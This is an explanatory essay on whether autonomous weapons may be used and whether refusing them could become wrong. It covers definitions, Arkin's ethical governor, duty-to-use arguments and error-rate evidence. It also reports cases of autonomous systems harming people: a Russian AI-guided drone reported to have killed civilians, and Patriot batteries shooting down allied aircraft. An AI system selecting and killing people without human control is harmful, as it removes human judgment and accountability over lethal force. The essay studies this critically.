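# The ethics of letting machines decide to kill, and whether refusing AI weapons could become immoral

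## When a weapon chooses its own target

An autonomous weapon, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Simple kinds, such as landmines and the automatic guns that many warships carry against incoming missiles, are old. Newer kinds can recognise more types of target and travel a long way to find them, sometimes using electronics that cost a few hundred dollars. Governments have argued about these weapons at the United Nations for more than a decade, and a conference in Geneva in November 2026 extended the talks by two years, the Turkish news channel Anews reported. Most of the moral debate has been about whether anyone may use them, but there is also an argument that refusing to use them could one day be wrong.

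The definition above is close to that of the US Department of Defense, which covers any weapon that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Engaging a target means applying force to it. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this the standard view and find it among governments, humanitarian organisations and many of the weapons' critics. The British defence ministry for some years used a stricter definition, reserving the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to say that it neither had nor wanted autonomous weapons. Lundgren and Wood object that the definition seems designed to allow that claim, and that it doesn't help people discuss the weapons armies actually have.

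*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), explains how a weapon "chooses" a target. The weapon's sensors measure such things as heat, shape, speed, weight or radio emissions. It strikes when the readings match its target profile, a generalised description of what to hit, such as the outline of a type of military vehicle or its radar signature. This doesn't require artificial intelligence or a machine that deliberates. The important feature is that the person who switched the weapon on does not know which object will produce the match, or exactly when and where. In the ICRC's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, the organisation's adviser Neil Davison says that the vehicle or the victim triggers the strike, rather than the user.

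### Approving, supervising, activating

People can be involved in an attack to different degrees, usually described as being in, on or out of "the loop". A human in the loop approves each attack. An ordinary remotely piloted drone, for example, fires only when its operator, who is watching the video, decides to press the button. With a human on the loop, the machine can carry out the attack by itself, but the human watches and can stop it. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, compares this to a car on cruise control, which holds its speed until the driver takes over. A human out of the loop activates the weapon and has no further part in what it hits.

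The line between supervising a weapon and merely activating it is blurry. A commander who turns on a sentry gun that fires at anything moving inside a marked area can also turn it off. *Warfare* still classes the gun as out of the loop, because it both selects and engages targets, and no human can monitor and react at anything like its speed. The Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun on warships, raises the same difficulty. According to ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, an operator facing too many incoming missiles can hand the gun over to an algorithm, which then finds and hits them. The American definition settles the matter by counting supervised weapons as autonomous too if they can select and attack targets without further input. That seems right, because an off switch is useful only to the extent that the person holding it has the time and information to use it.

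According to the ICRC, almost all autonomous weapons now in service have a supervisor who can intervene, and most are used against missiles, radars and warships where there are no civilians. People also disagree about how much a supervisor must understand and be able to change for a weapon to be under "meaningful human control".

### What the person chose and what the machine chose

The jargon hides a good deal, and it is more useful to take weapons one at a time and ask who settled what.

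An anti-tank mine is about the simplest weapon that counts as choosing its own target. People decide where and when to lay it and what kind of vehicle should set it off, and the mine then detonates without further human input. Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University who has called for a ban on autonomous weapons, said in a Jacobin interview, *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), that a modern anti-tank mine can tell a tractor from an armoured vehicle. Some models, he said, also count what passes overhead, so that the column is already inside the minefield when the first mine explodes. Sparrow finds it hard to get very worried about such mines. But even a simple device can do great harm if people leave it active for years where civilians walk. As the ICRC points out, armies have used mines in general with far fewer restrictions than other autonomous weapons, and the results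 were bad enough to produce treaties.

The Harpy, an Israeli weapon, is a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds something to crash into. Its users choose the area and the kind of target, which is air-defence radar. When somebody on the ground switches on a radar, the Harpy homes in on it. No one on the attacking side chose that particular radar or the moment of the attack. By contrast, a pilot might believe that there is an enemy radar ahead, judge it a legitimate target and fire a radar-guided missile. ChinaTalk classifies the pilot's weapon as "semi-autonomous", while Lundgren and Wood count missiles that home on radar among the autonomous weapons that have existed for decades. The hardware may be much the same in both cases, but the pilot had a particular radar in mind and the Harpy's users did not.

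People fire the American Long Range Anti-Ship Missile in the general direction of a group of enemy ships they have chosen. According to Sparrow, the missile holds profiles of the ships and attacks the most valuable one it recognises. The missiles can also fly in waves, so that once one has destroyed the first ship, the following missile selects the next most valuable. People therefore choose the fleet and decide what makes one ship more valuable than another, but the missile selects the individual ship.

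In the last case, an operator has already designated a tank or a man as the target when enemy jamming cuts the radio link, and the drone keeps chasing the target. Both sides in Ukraine have worked on weapons like this because jamming makes continuous remote control impossible along much of the front. Under the ICRC's definition, such a drone is not autonomous, since it only locks on to a target that a person chose beforehand. But choosing a target is separate from being able to stop the attack, and the operator has lost that second power. If the man throws down his rifle while the drone is closing in, nobody can call it back.

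### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. The New York Times reported on 24 August that an experimental artificial intelligence system, with no operator, had guided the drone that killed them. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a Russian news site's summary of that article, gives the reasons for this conclusion.

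The Molniya drones flew in a group of about six. They sent no radio signals, and they had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. Inside, investigators found an unencrypted Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that costs a few hundred dollars. Ukrainian experts said they found terrain images for keeping the drone on course, and code showing what kinds of object it was trained to recognise and attack. They believe an operator programmed the drone to fly to a particular station, and that it picked its own final target, such as a propane tank, as it approached.

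Missing antennas and silent radios make it very likely that no one was steering the drone. They do not show that it selected a target, because a drone with no radio might simply fly to a fixed point on a map. The claim that it selected one depends on the code, which Ukrainian officials examined and described, and Ukraine is a party to the war. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* adds that reporters photographed the computers in two other wrecks and that Nvidia confirmed what they were. The wreck of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the Times article.

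This may not have been the first killing of its kind. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, called it the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with an autonomous system, which leaves open earlier killings of soldiers or by other countries' drones. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) repeats a Ukrainian manufacturer's claim that, in a test near Bakhmut two years earlier, ten quadcopters flew towards the front with instructions to destroy whatever they met and killed two Russian soldiers. That account also relies on the word of an interested party.

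Even if the Ukrainian account is correct in every detail, Sparrow doubts that the drone was fully autonomous. People had decided that it should attack gas cylinders, which station to point it at, and to launch it. To him, it resembles the drone that keeps chasing a designated tank through jamming. The reported civilian deaths and the use of a chip that almost anyone can buy did strike him as new.

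Diplomats have worked on the same boundary. A group of government experts, meeting under the UN treaty on conventional weapons, adopted a report on autonomous weapons by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair later told a UN meeting. An earlier draft, CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), already provided that a weapon can count as autonomous even if a human set the parameters of its targets. Before the adoption, the chair explained how the group understood the final wording, according to an automatic UN transcript that is not an official document. If people choose only a category of target and the system determines which objects within it to attack, the system still counts as autonomous. The case is different if the attackers have themselves identified a specific group, such as a particular formation.

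This does not resolve Sparrow's doubt. "Propane tanks" is a category, but once an operator has picked out one station, the tanks there look rather like a specific group. The answer depends on whether the target was the station or the individual tank. The anti-ship missile is a doubtful case for the same reason, because it was fired at one known squadron.

It may not matter much morally which version of the story is true, since in every version a person chose to send explosives to a place where civilians buy fuel. The Insider also reports that the drone never reached its target, because it failed to get around a building and blew up nearby. These deaths are therefore poor evidence about how well machines tell soldiers from civilians, and no published detail of the attack indicates that the drone was meant to do so.

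### The rules an attack has to satisfy

Three rules of international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, come up throughout the debate.

The principle of distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only the former. A sniper may shoot a soldier on guard duty, but not the farmer in the next field, or the same soldier once he has raised his hands to surrender.

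Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects is excessive in relation to the military advantage. Blowing up a large ammunition depot may be lawful even though the blast will probably kill someone who lives beside it, but it is unlawful to bring down a block of flats full of people to kill one rifleman on the roof.

Precautions are the feasible steps that attackers must take to spare civilians. If an air force can destroy a bridge just as well at three in the morning as at rush hour, it has to wait for the night. The duty also covers the choice of weapon. If two available bombs would both do the job but only one would leave the neighbouring houses standing, the attacker should use that one.

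Autonomous weapons make these rules harder to apply mainly because the user must judge targets in advance. A soldier who fires a rifle judges the target as he fires, but someone who activates a Harpy must judge targets that have not yet appeared. The ICRC therefore argues that the attack begins at activation, though it concedes that lawyers disagree about this. On its view, the user must be satisfied at that moment that every strike the weapon might make, anywhere in its area while it is active, would be lawful. This is manageable for a warship, which is a military object by nature and will still be one in an hour. A petrol station is a civilian object that becomes a lawful target only in particular circumstances, such as when an army is fuelling its tanks there, and a propane tank looks the same to a sensor either way. People are even harder to judge in advance, since they surrender, get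 wounded, or put down a weapon and go home. The ICRC concludes that a new treaty should prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. States that reject such a treaty accept the three rules but dispute this conclusion.

All three rules concern how an army fights. Philosophers have long distinguished just conduct in war, or *jus in bello*, from the justice of going to war, or *jus ad bellum*. An invader whose troops never harm a civilian is still fighting an unjust war, and a country that shells a crowded market commits a crime even if it is defending itself. Some philosophers think this separation is too strict, arguing that soldiers who fight for an unjust cause have no right to kill even enemy soldiers. On either view, a more discriminating weapon does not justify an invasion. It can only reduce wrongful attacks, meaning mistaken or deliberate attacks on people or objects that the attacker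 had no permission to attack.

Some philosophers, officers and weapons makers argue that once autonomous weapons make fewer wrongful attacks than people do at the same task, it will become wrong to withhold them, and that anyone who still does will bear some of the blame for the victims a machine would have spared. Others reject this claim. It depends on how future weapons perform, so a person can accept it and still believe that no army has such a weapon today.

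## The argument that withholding autonomy is wrong

Written out in full, the duty-to-use argument has four premises:

1. For some military task, an autonomous weapon makes a smaller share of wrongful attacks than whatever the army would otherwise use.
2. If the army withholds the weapon, it will make much the same attacks by those other means.
3. An army must choose the means that wrongs the fewest people, as long as it can still achieve a legitimate aim at a reasonable cost.
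4. No other objection to the weapon is strong enough to outweigh the harm it would prevent.

If all four premises are true, the army does wrong by withholding the weapon. The premises about how often the weapon hits the wrong people and what the army would do without it are empirical. The duty to choose the less harmful means is a moral premise. The last premise is mostly moral too, but it also depends on predictions, such as who else will get the weapons.

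Some people make this argument on behalf of civilians, who would be spared by a weapon that better distinguishes them from combatants. Others make it on behalf of the army's own soldiers, whom a machine can replace in dangerous or distressing work. Writers often treat these as one argument, but the two claims need different evidence. If a machine makes as many mistakes as a soldier, it does nothing for civilians, but it might still keep the soldier alive.

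### The duty to civilians

The best-known version of this argument comes from Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he starts from how badly people behave in war, drawing on a US Army survey of troops in Iraq, and asks whether a machine could do better, though he doesn't expect it to behave perfectly.

Arkin's main reason for optimism is that a robot has no life to protect. A soldier at a checkpoint may shoot an approaching driver who might be a bomber, because waiting could get the soldier killed. A commander can order a robot to wait, or to go closer and look, and if the driver is a bomber, the army loses some equipment. A robot also doesn't feel fear, or the rage a soldier may feel when a friend dies. Arkin hopes it could also avoid "scenario fulfilment", people's tendency under stress to fit new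 information to what they already expect. He cites the American warship Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, as a probable case. Better sensors and faster processing might help, and a robot working beside soldiers could report any crimes they commit.

Several of these advantages don't depend on autonomy. The pilot of a large drone may be sitting in Nevada, so she too can wait without risking her life, and her aircraft can carry the same sensors and record the same crimes. Autonomy would help with her remaining faults, such as tiredness, anger and fixed ideas. That gain is smaller than the one Arkin gets by comparing a robot with a frightened man at a checkpoint.

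In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), Arkin writes that if robots could follow the law at least as well as soldiers do, there could be "a moral requirement" to use them. He thinks that standard is achievable, "but not soon and not easily", and at first only in narrow situations where the robots work alongside soldiers.

### The ethical governor

Arkin's laboratory also built a prototype of the software that would keep such a robot within the law, partly with money from the US Army Research Office. He called it an ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. It sits between a drone's control program and its weapons, and must approve any attack the program proposes before the drone can carry it out.

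The governor first turns sensor readings, maps and mission orders into simple statements, such as that the target is inside the permitted zone or that a hospital is nearby. The recognition software assigns a level of certainty to its identification of the target as a combatant, and planners set the required minimum before the mission. Below that minimum, the drone may not fire, but it may move to get a better view.

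Next, the governor checks the proposed attack against a list of prohibitions. Some come from the laws of war and stay in permanent memory. Others come from the rules of engagement, the orders that set when troops on a particular mission may use force. A single violation stops the attack. If there are no violations, the governor still allows the attack only if an order requires attacking this kind of target.

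If there is such an order, the governor chooses a weapon and a release point. It starts with the most effective weapon and finds every point from which that weapon would destroy the target without violating a prohibition. It estimates the deaths and damage for each point and keeps the one with the lowest total. It then checks that total against a table of how much collateral damage is acceptable at each of five levels of military importance, from none at the lowest to a great deal at the highest. If the expected damage is too high, the governor tries a less effective weapon, and if no weapon passes, the drone doesn't fire.

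The laboratory tested this on a simulated drone. In one scenario, enemy soldiers have gathered for a funeral inside the permitted zone, and the control program tries to attack them. The governor stops it because the rules protect cemeteries as cultural property. In another, a convoy stands between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor finds a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spares both buildings, although the bomb may kill the people in the taxi.

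These demonstrations show that a program can apply rules to facts. They provide almost no evidence about whether a drone would get the facts right, since the simulation supplied them. If the recognition software misidentifies farmers with spades as soldiers with rifles, and does so with high confidence, the governor will allow the attack. The laboratory acknowledged that accurate recognition was a major assumption of the work, and Arkin calls the research "baby-steps". The program doesn't really solve proportionality either. A person makes the difficult judgment when filling in the table, and the values in the prototype were made up.

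Dakota Digital Academy's *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems* goes further, using the American attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015. It claims that a drone of Arkin's type would not have fired on its own, because its rules would have included the hospital's coordinates and its cameras could have recognised a protective emblem on a roof. That is plausible, if somebody had entered the right coordinates. But the same list of coordinates could block a weapon that a human crew aims, so Kunduz is a better argument for the governor than for letting a machine choose targets. The article also concedes that another army could build the robots to fire when in doubt.

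### What the army would do instead

Daniel Statman, a philosopher at the University of Haifa, compares drones with the weapons armies would use instead. In *Drones, Robots and the Ethics of War*, he answers the complaint that drones endanger civilians by arguing that an army without them would still fight, but with tanks and helicopters, which are less precise and would almost certainly kill more civilians. He sees the move towards unmanned and increasingly autonomous weapons as "significant moral progress", and in a handbook chapter, *Drones and Robots*, he calls the arguments against killer robots "pretty weak".

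He is probably right about many battles, but he writes mainly about drones piloted by people. Evidence that these are more precise than tanks doesn't show that removing the pilot would make them more precise still. Armies also make some attacks only because they have drones. If a government would never have sent a helicopter into a distant village to kill one man, the alternative to the drone strike was no attack.

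The lawyer Yuval Shany, a former member of the UN Human Rights Committee, adds that machines must be compared with real soldiers, who make mistakes and sometimes commit crimes. In *To Use AI or Not to Use AI*, Shany (2024) expects machines to make more accurate decisions than soldiers "sooner or later". He also points out that armies could give machines stricter rules than they give people, such as never firing first, checking every target twice, or accepting no civilian casualties. This adds to Arkin's case because soldiers would risk their lives by letting the enemy shoot first, which is a lot to ask of them.

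Modern Diplomacy's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2024) draws on Shany for the idea that deploying such weapons may become a moral obligation. Shany reports the claim as one that others have made, so he should not count as its defender. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) argue against autonomous weapons even if the weapons follow the rules better than people do. They accept that a machine could comply with the law, but still value a human's ability to choose not to use force. They reject the last of the four premises.

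Governments have made a more cautious version of the case. The United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), a working paper for the UN talks, lists five ways in which the technology could protect civilians:

- ammunition and mines that destroy or disable themselves
- software that finds civilians in hours of drone video
- better predictions of what a bomb will destroy
- weapons that identify and track their own targets
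- robots and sensors that give troops under attack more time before they have to fire back

Most of these would help a human commander and don't require a machine to choose anything. Even in the section on automatic targeting, the most striking example, the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam, involves a different technology. American aircraft attacked the bridge for seven years, in hundreds of sorties, before a handful of laser-guided bombs destroyed it. But people had chosen the bridge, and the new bombs were only better at hitting it. A more relevant example is a bomb whose submunitions each search for a tank or armoured vehicle instead of scattering over the area. The paper concludes that states should encourage this kind of innovation and not ban it, which is a weaker claim than that an army would be wrong to refuse to use the results.

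### Whether the law already requires it

The law by itself partly supports the duty-to-use argument, because the precautions it requires include the choice of weapon. If a commander can use a lawful autonomous munition as easily as an unguided rocket, and good evidence shows that the autonomous munition would endanger fewer bystanders, the law may well require her to use it or something equally safe.

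However, the duty covers only what is feasible in a particular attack, so it doesn't oblige a government to buy or invent a better weapon. It also applies only to a choice among lawful weapons, so it can't settle whether autonomous weapons should be lawful, which states are debating. The commander also needs evidence relevant to her specific attack, and a low error rate on a desert test range is weak evidence of how a weapon will perform in a town.

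Arkin finds a moral version of this duty in his opponents' work. Human Rights Watch campaigns against autonomous weapons, but in 2003, he says, it treated using precision-guided munitions in cities as a moral imperative. He thinks it contradicts itself by demanding a ban on robots before anyone has found out whether they would protect civilians better. The two positions seem more consistent than he allows. A guided bomb has to hit the building that a person chose, but an autonomous weapon also has to choose the right building, and accurate aim is not evidence that it can do so.

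Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, put the argument more bluntly on Fox News Sunday in 2025. According to Thubron's *Palmer Luckey says AI should be allowed to decide who lives*, he said there is "no moral high ground in using inferior technology", even if it lets people say they never allow a robot to decide who dies. Anduril makes drones and other military hardware that run on its own AI software, so Luckey stands to make money if governments agree with him. That is a good reason not to take his word for how well the machines perform, though it doesn't make his argument wrong.

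"Inferior" is also ambiguous. Luckey said that anyone who kills people should minimise collateral damage, and also that the important thing is to be as effective as possible. A cheap drone that destroys more tanks for the same money than an older weapon may be more effective and still kill more bystanders. If so, there is some moral high ground in using the older weapon.

### The duty to soldiers

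The argument on behalf of soldiers starts with Bradley Strawser, a philosopher at the Naval Postgraduate School in California. In 2010 he defended a principle of unnecessary risk, roughly that a state should not expose its soldiers to lethal danger if it can complete the mission without doing so. If a drone can destroy an ammunition depot as well as a crewed aircraft can, a commander who sends the crew risks their lives needlessly. Strawser concluded that an army must use drones in place of crewed aircraft wherever it can do so "without a significant loss of capability". The principle covers only just actions, so an invader cannot appeal to it.

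Strawser did not extend his principle to autonomous weapons, though writers sometimes treat him as an ally of the duty-to-use argument. He considered the extension but held that the principled objections to these weapons were strong enough to override his principle. Erich Riesen, then a doctoral student at the University of Colorado, quotes the passage in *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, published on the American Philosophical Association's blog. In 2015, Strawser and his colleagues went on to argue that such weapons would necessarily lack moral judgment.

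Another difficulty is that someone who flies a drone from another continent is already safe, so taking the decision away from her saves no lives on her own side. (Crews of small drones near the front are less safe.) In *The Moral Case for the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Riesen (2022) responds by widening the principle to cover psychological risks, such as post-traumatic stress, and moral risks, meaning the risk of becoming blameworthy for a wrongful killing. He argues that a state should spare its soldiers all such risks where it can. Since autonomous weapons would put fewer people in the position of deciding to kill, and no other method would protect soldiers as well, he concludes that a state fighting a just war should use them.

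Riesen's version requires only that the machines follow the laws of war as reliably, on average, as weapons with a human in the loop. Soldiers would then be better off without civilians being worse off. He describes the duty as *prima facie*, meaning that it holds unless stronger reasons outweigh it, and he doesn't claim that the reasons overall favour using the weapons.

The unusual step in Riesen's argument concerns blame. He imagines a strike on a house that contains three terrorists and three civilians. Either one commander makes the decision, or a panel of eleven ethicists, civilians and officers votes on it in secret. The strike would be wrong, but both the commander and the panel would approve it. Riesen prefers the panel because he thinks it is worse for one person to carry all the guilt than for eleven to share it. He compares guilt to pain, arguing that it is better for a hundred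 people to suffer one unit each than for one person to suffer a hundred. When an autonomous weapon kills the wrong person, he argues, the blame likewise spreads among designers, testers, officials and officers, so less of it falls on an eighteen-year-old soldier.

Pain is bad for the person who feels it and usually does nobody else any good, but the prospect of blame makes people careful. Riesen replies that spreading the blame can't make a machine careless. But it could make the designers careless, or the officer who decides where to send the machine. A relative of the three civilians might also think that how comfortably the killers live with their guilt should count for little in the choice.

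The psychological claim is stronger, though Riesen admits that it is empirical and partly a hunch. He expects people to suffer less the further they are from a wrongful killing. Yet he also says that drone pilots, who may be thousands of miles away, can develop post-traumatic stress at rates as high as those of troops on the ground, so physical distance alone evidently doesn't protect people. Riesen may still be right, because pilots watch their victims, sometimes for hours, and the designers of an autonomous weapon would not. But one of his readers pointed out that some people who worked on the atomic bomb felt guilty afterwards, even though they hadn't known what they were building.

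T. X. Hammes, a military researcher, makes a simpler appeal to soldiers' interests in the Atlantic Council's *Autonomous weapons are the moral choice* (2023). He argues that it is "morally imperative" for democracies to develop and field autonomous weapons and, if necessary, use them. He says that sending citizens to war without the weapons to win is about as unethical as any decision he can imagine. Because this argument appeals to victory as well as safety, it depends heavily on whether the war is just. Hammes accepts that refusing autonomy was right when American drone crews spent days or weeks studying a single target and consulted lawyers before they struck. He applies his imperative to large wars in which jamming cuts the radio link to drones and there are too many drones for people to fly.

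### More attacks, fewer mistakes in each

So far the comparison has been between one attack and another. For civilians, what counts is the total:

wrongful deaths = attacks × share of attacks that are wrongful × deaths per wrongful attack

In a hypothetical war, human crews make 100 attacks, of which 10% are wrongful. Only 5% of machine attacks are wrongful, but machines are cheap and need no crew, so the army makes 300 attacks with them. Each wrongful attack kills two people.

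| | Attacks | Share wrongful | Wrongful attacks | Wrongful deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human crews | 100 | 10% | 10 | 20 |
| Machines, same number of attacks | 100 | 5% | 5 | 10 |
| Machines, three times as many attacks | 300 | 5% | 15 | 30 |

The machines make errors half as often as the crews, but the army that relies on them wrongly kills ten more people because it attacks more than twice as often. The last term of the formula, the number of people killed per wrongful attack, can reverse the result. If the machines carry smaller warheads that kill one person per wrongful attack, their 300 attacks cause 15 wrongful deaths, compared with the crews' 20.

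Suppose the duty applies to each attack separately, so that a commander must always choose the means less likely to make the attack wrongful. The army in the bottom row obeys this rule 300 times, and every commander who takes the attack as settled is right to choose the machine. But the government may still have been wrong to buy the machines, because without them most of those attacks would never have happened. The argument therefore depends on the premise that the army would make much the same attacks anyway, though its defenders spend much less time on this premise than on error rates.

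They could reply that the machines aren't to blame for the extra attacks, and that the best policy is in the middle row, where the army has the machines and shows restraint. That's true, but a government that expects its army to make 300 attacks can't justify buying the machines by pointing to restraint it doesn't expect. A better reply is that the extra attacks might replace something worse, such as shelling, or end the war sooner. The sum then has to include the shelling and the length of the war. It might well favour the machines, but we can't tell from a test of how well they recognise tanks.

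Hammes gives some reason to expect more attacks. He predicts thousands of drones in the air at once and says that only autonomy makes such numbers possible. Armies, he writes, will no longer have the "luxury" of debating a single target. This is a strong military argument for autonomy, but it also implies less care over each attack. Riesen considers the related worry that governments will start more wars if fewer of their soldiers die. He answers that this applies to every technology that makes fighting safer, including piloted drones, and that nobody has shown autonomy to be different. This is a fair answer to someone who already accepts drones, but any extra wars would still add to the total number of deaths.

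The formula also leaves out civilians killed as a proportionate side effect of lawful attacks. Other things being equal, their number also rises with the number of attacks, even if the machine never mistakes a civilian for a soldier.

### How good a machine would have to be

Even if the number of attacks stays the same, the standard "better than a human" depends on which human is meant. Dakota Digital Academy defends Arkin's proposal as requiring machines to perform better than the average soldier. Riesen requires the machine only to match the average weapon with a person in the loop, but this may be a harder test because a drone pilot is in less immediate danger than an infantryman.

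The average crew's record is a strange standard for deciding whether an army has a duty to use a machine, because the army can choose which crews it sends. For example, the average crew might make wrongful attacks 10% of the time, the best crews 4% and the machine 5%. If there are enough of the best crews for the whole job, using the machine will lead to more wrongful deaths. If they can handle only a third of the attacks, they should carry those out, and the machine may be the right choice for the rest. The army should therefore compare the machine with the best crew available for each attack.

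In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller (2015) offer a more careful set of thresholds. They reject adding up everyone's gains and losses, and ask whether a weapon distributes risk fairly. As Modern Diplomacy summarises their view, using autonomous weapons is wrong if they increase the danger to civilians on the other side, even if they save a larger number of the army's own soldiers. Those civilians never agreed to the risk and get nothing in return. An army may use the weapons if the danger to these civilians stays the same or falls, and may be obliged to if it falls a lot. The army must also choose the system that imposes the lowest risk, even when every available system is better than a human.

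Under this last requirement, whether an army has a duty to use a weapon depends on how it compares with the best available alternative. A machine that is safer than the average crew might be permissible, but it can't be obligatory if the army has an even safer option, such as a more patient crew, a crew that uses the same recognition software as a check, or no attack at all when the target isn't worth the risk. The requirement also limits the argument on behalf of soldiers. Sparing a pilot from trauma is a good reason to choose one of two equally safe weapons over the other, but on Simpson and Müller's view it can't justify choosing a weapon that is more dangerous to civilians.

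### Research before deployment

A duty to find out whether such machines are possible is much easier to defend than a duty to use them. Research needs only a reasonable chance of success, while deployment needs evidence that a particular weapon is safer than the alternatives where the army means to use it. Arkin opposed an outright ban because it would end the inquiry too early, but he supported a moratorium on deployment until the weapons could meet international standards. Hammes, by contrast, complains that the Pentagon's approval process is slow and sees a moral imperative to deploy quickly.

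Riesen's second argument is also about development. Losing a robot kills no one, so a robot could try to disarm or capture people whom soldiers would have to shoot. He mentions the engineer John Canning's idea of a "dream machine" that attacks weapons instead of the people carrying them. If such a machine is possible, a ban on research could lead to more deaths on both sides, including among enemy soldiers, whom the other versions of the argument mostly ignore. Riesen concedes that a remotely controlled robot could take the same risks. Someone who accepts a duty to develop non-lethal robots could therefore pay for the research and still insist that a person operate them.

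Research has risks too, because software that recognises armed men can be copied, and whoever copies it may leave out the governor. Arkin thinks the use of autonomous weapons is probably inevitable and a ban would be unenforceable, which would make a moratorium hard to enforce as well. But much of the research he wants, especially on telling combatants from civilians, would be useful even to an army that never let a machine make the final choice.

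## Whether machines make fewer wrongful attacks than people

Testing the first premise of the duty-to-use argument, that machines make fewer wrongful attacks than people, requires error rates for both at the same task in similar conditions. These rates are hard to find because armies count the bombs they drop much more carefully than the people they hit by mistake, and weapons that choose their own targets have mostly been used far from civilians.

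### What soldiers in Iraq reported about themselves

Arkin's low opinion of how human soldiers behave draws on a survey that the US Army Surgeon General's office carried out in Iraq between 28 August and 3 October 2006. The researchers gave an anonymous questionnaire to 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines. The Army's earlier mental health surveys in Iraq had not asked about ethics. Commanders there requested the ethics questions to help them improve training, according to Harben (2007), in *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released*.

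The Associated Press (2007) reported that only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the Marines surveyed agreed that troops should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect, and that 36% of soldiers and 39% of Marines would have allowed torture to get important information. Fewer than half would have reported a comrade for mistreating a civilian, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*. About 10% admitted abusing non-combatants or damaging their property. Most of that was property damage, but 4% of the soldiers and 7% of the Marines said they had hit or kicked a non-combatant unnecessarily. Soldiers who screened positive for mental health problems were twice as likely to have done so.

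This is decent evidence that many troops held ugly views and that some acted on them. It doesn't give a rate of wrongful attacks, because nobody asked the troops how often they had opened fire, or how often at the wrong person. A soldier who killed a family at a checkpoint, believing the driver was a bomber, could honestly have reported no abuse. People also tend to under-report their own crimes, even anonymously, but they risk nothing by agreeing with a harsh statement about torture.

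In the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*, acting Surgeon General Gale Pollock says that the troops who had these thoughts did not act on them or mistreat anyone. That is hard to reconcile with the 10% who said they had. But she was right that an attitude is different from an act, and writers who quote the 47% as if it measured atrocities overlook this difference.

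The human baseline can also improve. *Engaged Leadership and Battlefield Ethics* identifies low levels of training and poor unit discipline as key indicators of misconduct. Some soldiers in Iraq later took an ethics course run by their own leaders. Before the course, 54 of 397 soldiers (13.6%) reported unnecessary damage to private property, compared with 21 of 421 (5%) afterward. The share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant rose from 36% to 59%. These are self-reports too, and soldiers who have just taken an ethics course know which answers are expected. But if even half of the improvement was real, an army that wants fewer abuses could try ethics training before robots, at lower cost.

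### The Patriot's record in 2003

The Patriot, an American air-defence system, has a better-documented record than any drone. Its radar and software track and classify whatever is flying nearby, and in automatic mode it can fire without waiting for its crew. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, apparently successfully, but also shot down two allied aircraft.

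On the night of 22 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, the kind that homes in on radars. The jet did not answer the electronic query that should have identified it as friendly. The battery's crew, who had about a minute to decide, fired and killed Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. On 2 April, the system mistook an American F/A-18 for a ballistic missile, and Patriots shot it down and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Between these two incidents, an American F-16's instruments warned its pilot that a hostile radar had locked on to him. He fired at the radar and hit it. It belonged to a Patriot battery, but nobody was hurt.

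The Patriot batteries' error rate can be measured per attack or per sighting. The batteries engaged eleven targets, and two of them (18%) were friendly. But allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the main phase of the war, with some sixty Patriot batteries below them. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, pointed out in 2005 that the batteries may have had millions of opportunities to mistake a friendly aircraft for an enemy. Measured per sighting, errors were very rare. The duty-to-use argument concerns the share of attacks that are wrongful, so the 18% is the relevant figure, although eleven engagements are far too few to estimate that share well.

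The incidents are also a poor test of full autonomy, since the people who shot down the Tornado believed what their screens showed. The Defense Science Board found that the Army had trained its crews to trust the software, which suited a war with heavy missile attacks and very few friendly aircraft, but they fought a war with few missile attacks and many friendly aircraft. The Army has changed the Patriot since, so these numbers are not a reliable guide to its present error rate. They do show that a machine with a good record in one set of conditions can make deadly mistakes in another, even in a task much simpler than telling a farmer from a rifleman.

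### Hits and targets in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has produced many more attacks by drones with some kind of AI guidance. The typical weapon is a small first-person-view drone, which a pilot steers into the target while watching through its camera. In February 2025, Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, estimated that 60% to 80% of Ukraine's first-person-view drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the sector of the front and the pilot's skill. Jamming causes many of the failures, but software that steers the last part of the flight can compensate for it. In a March 2025 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Bondar put the success rate at 10% to 20% for drones under manual control and 70% to 80% for those with autonomous navigation. With autonomous navigation, one or two drones could achieve what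 would otherwise take eight or nine.

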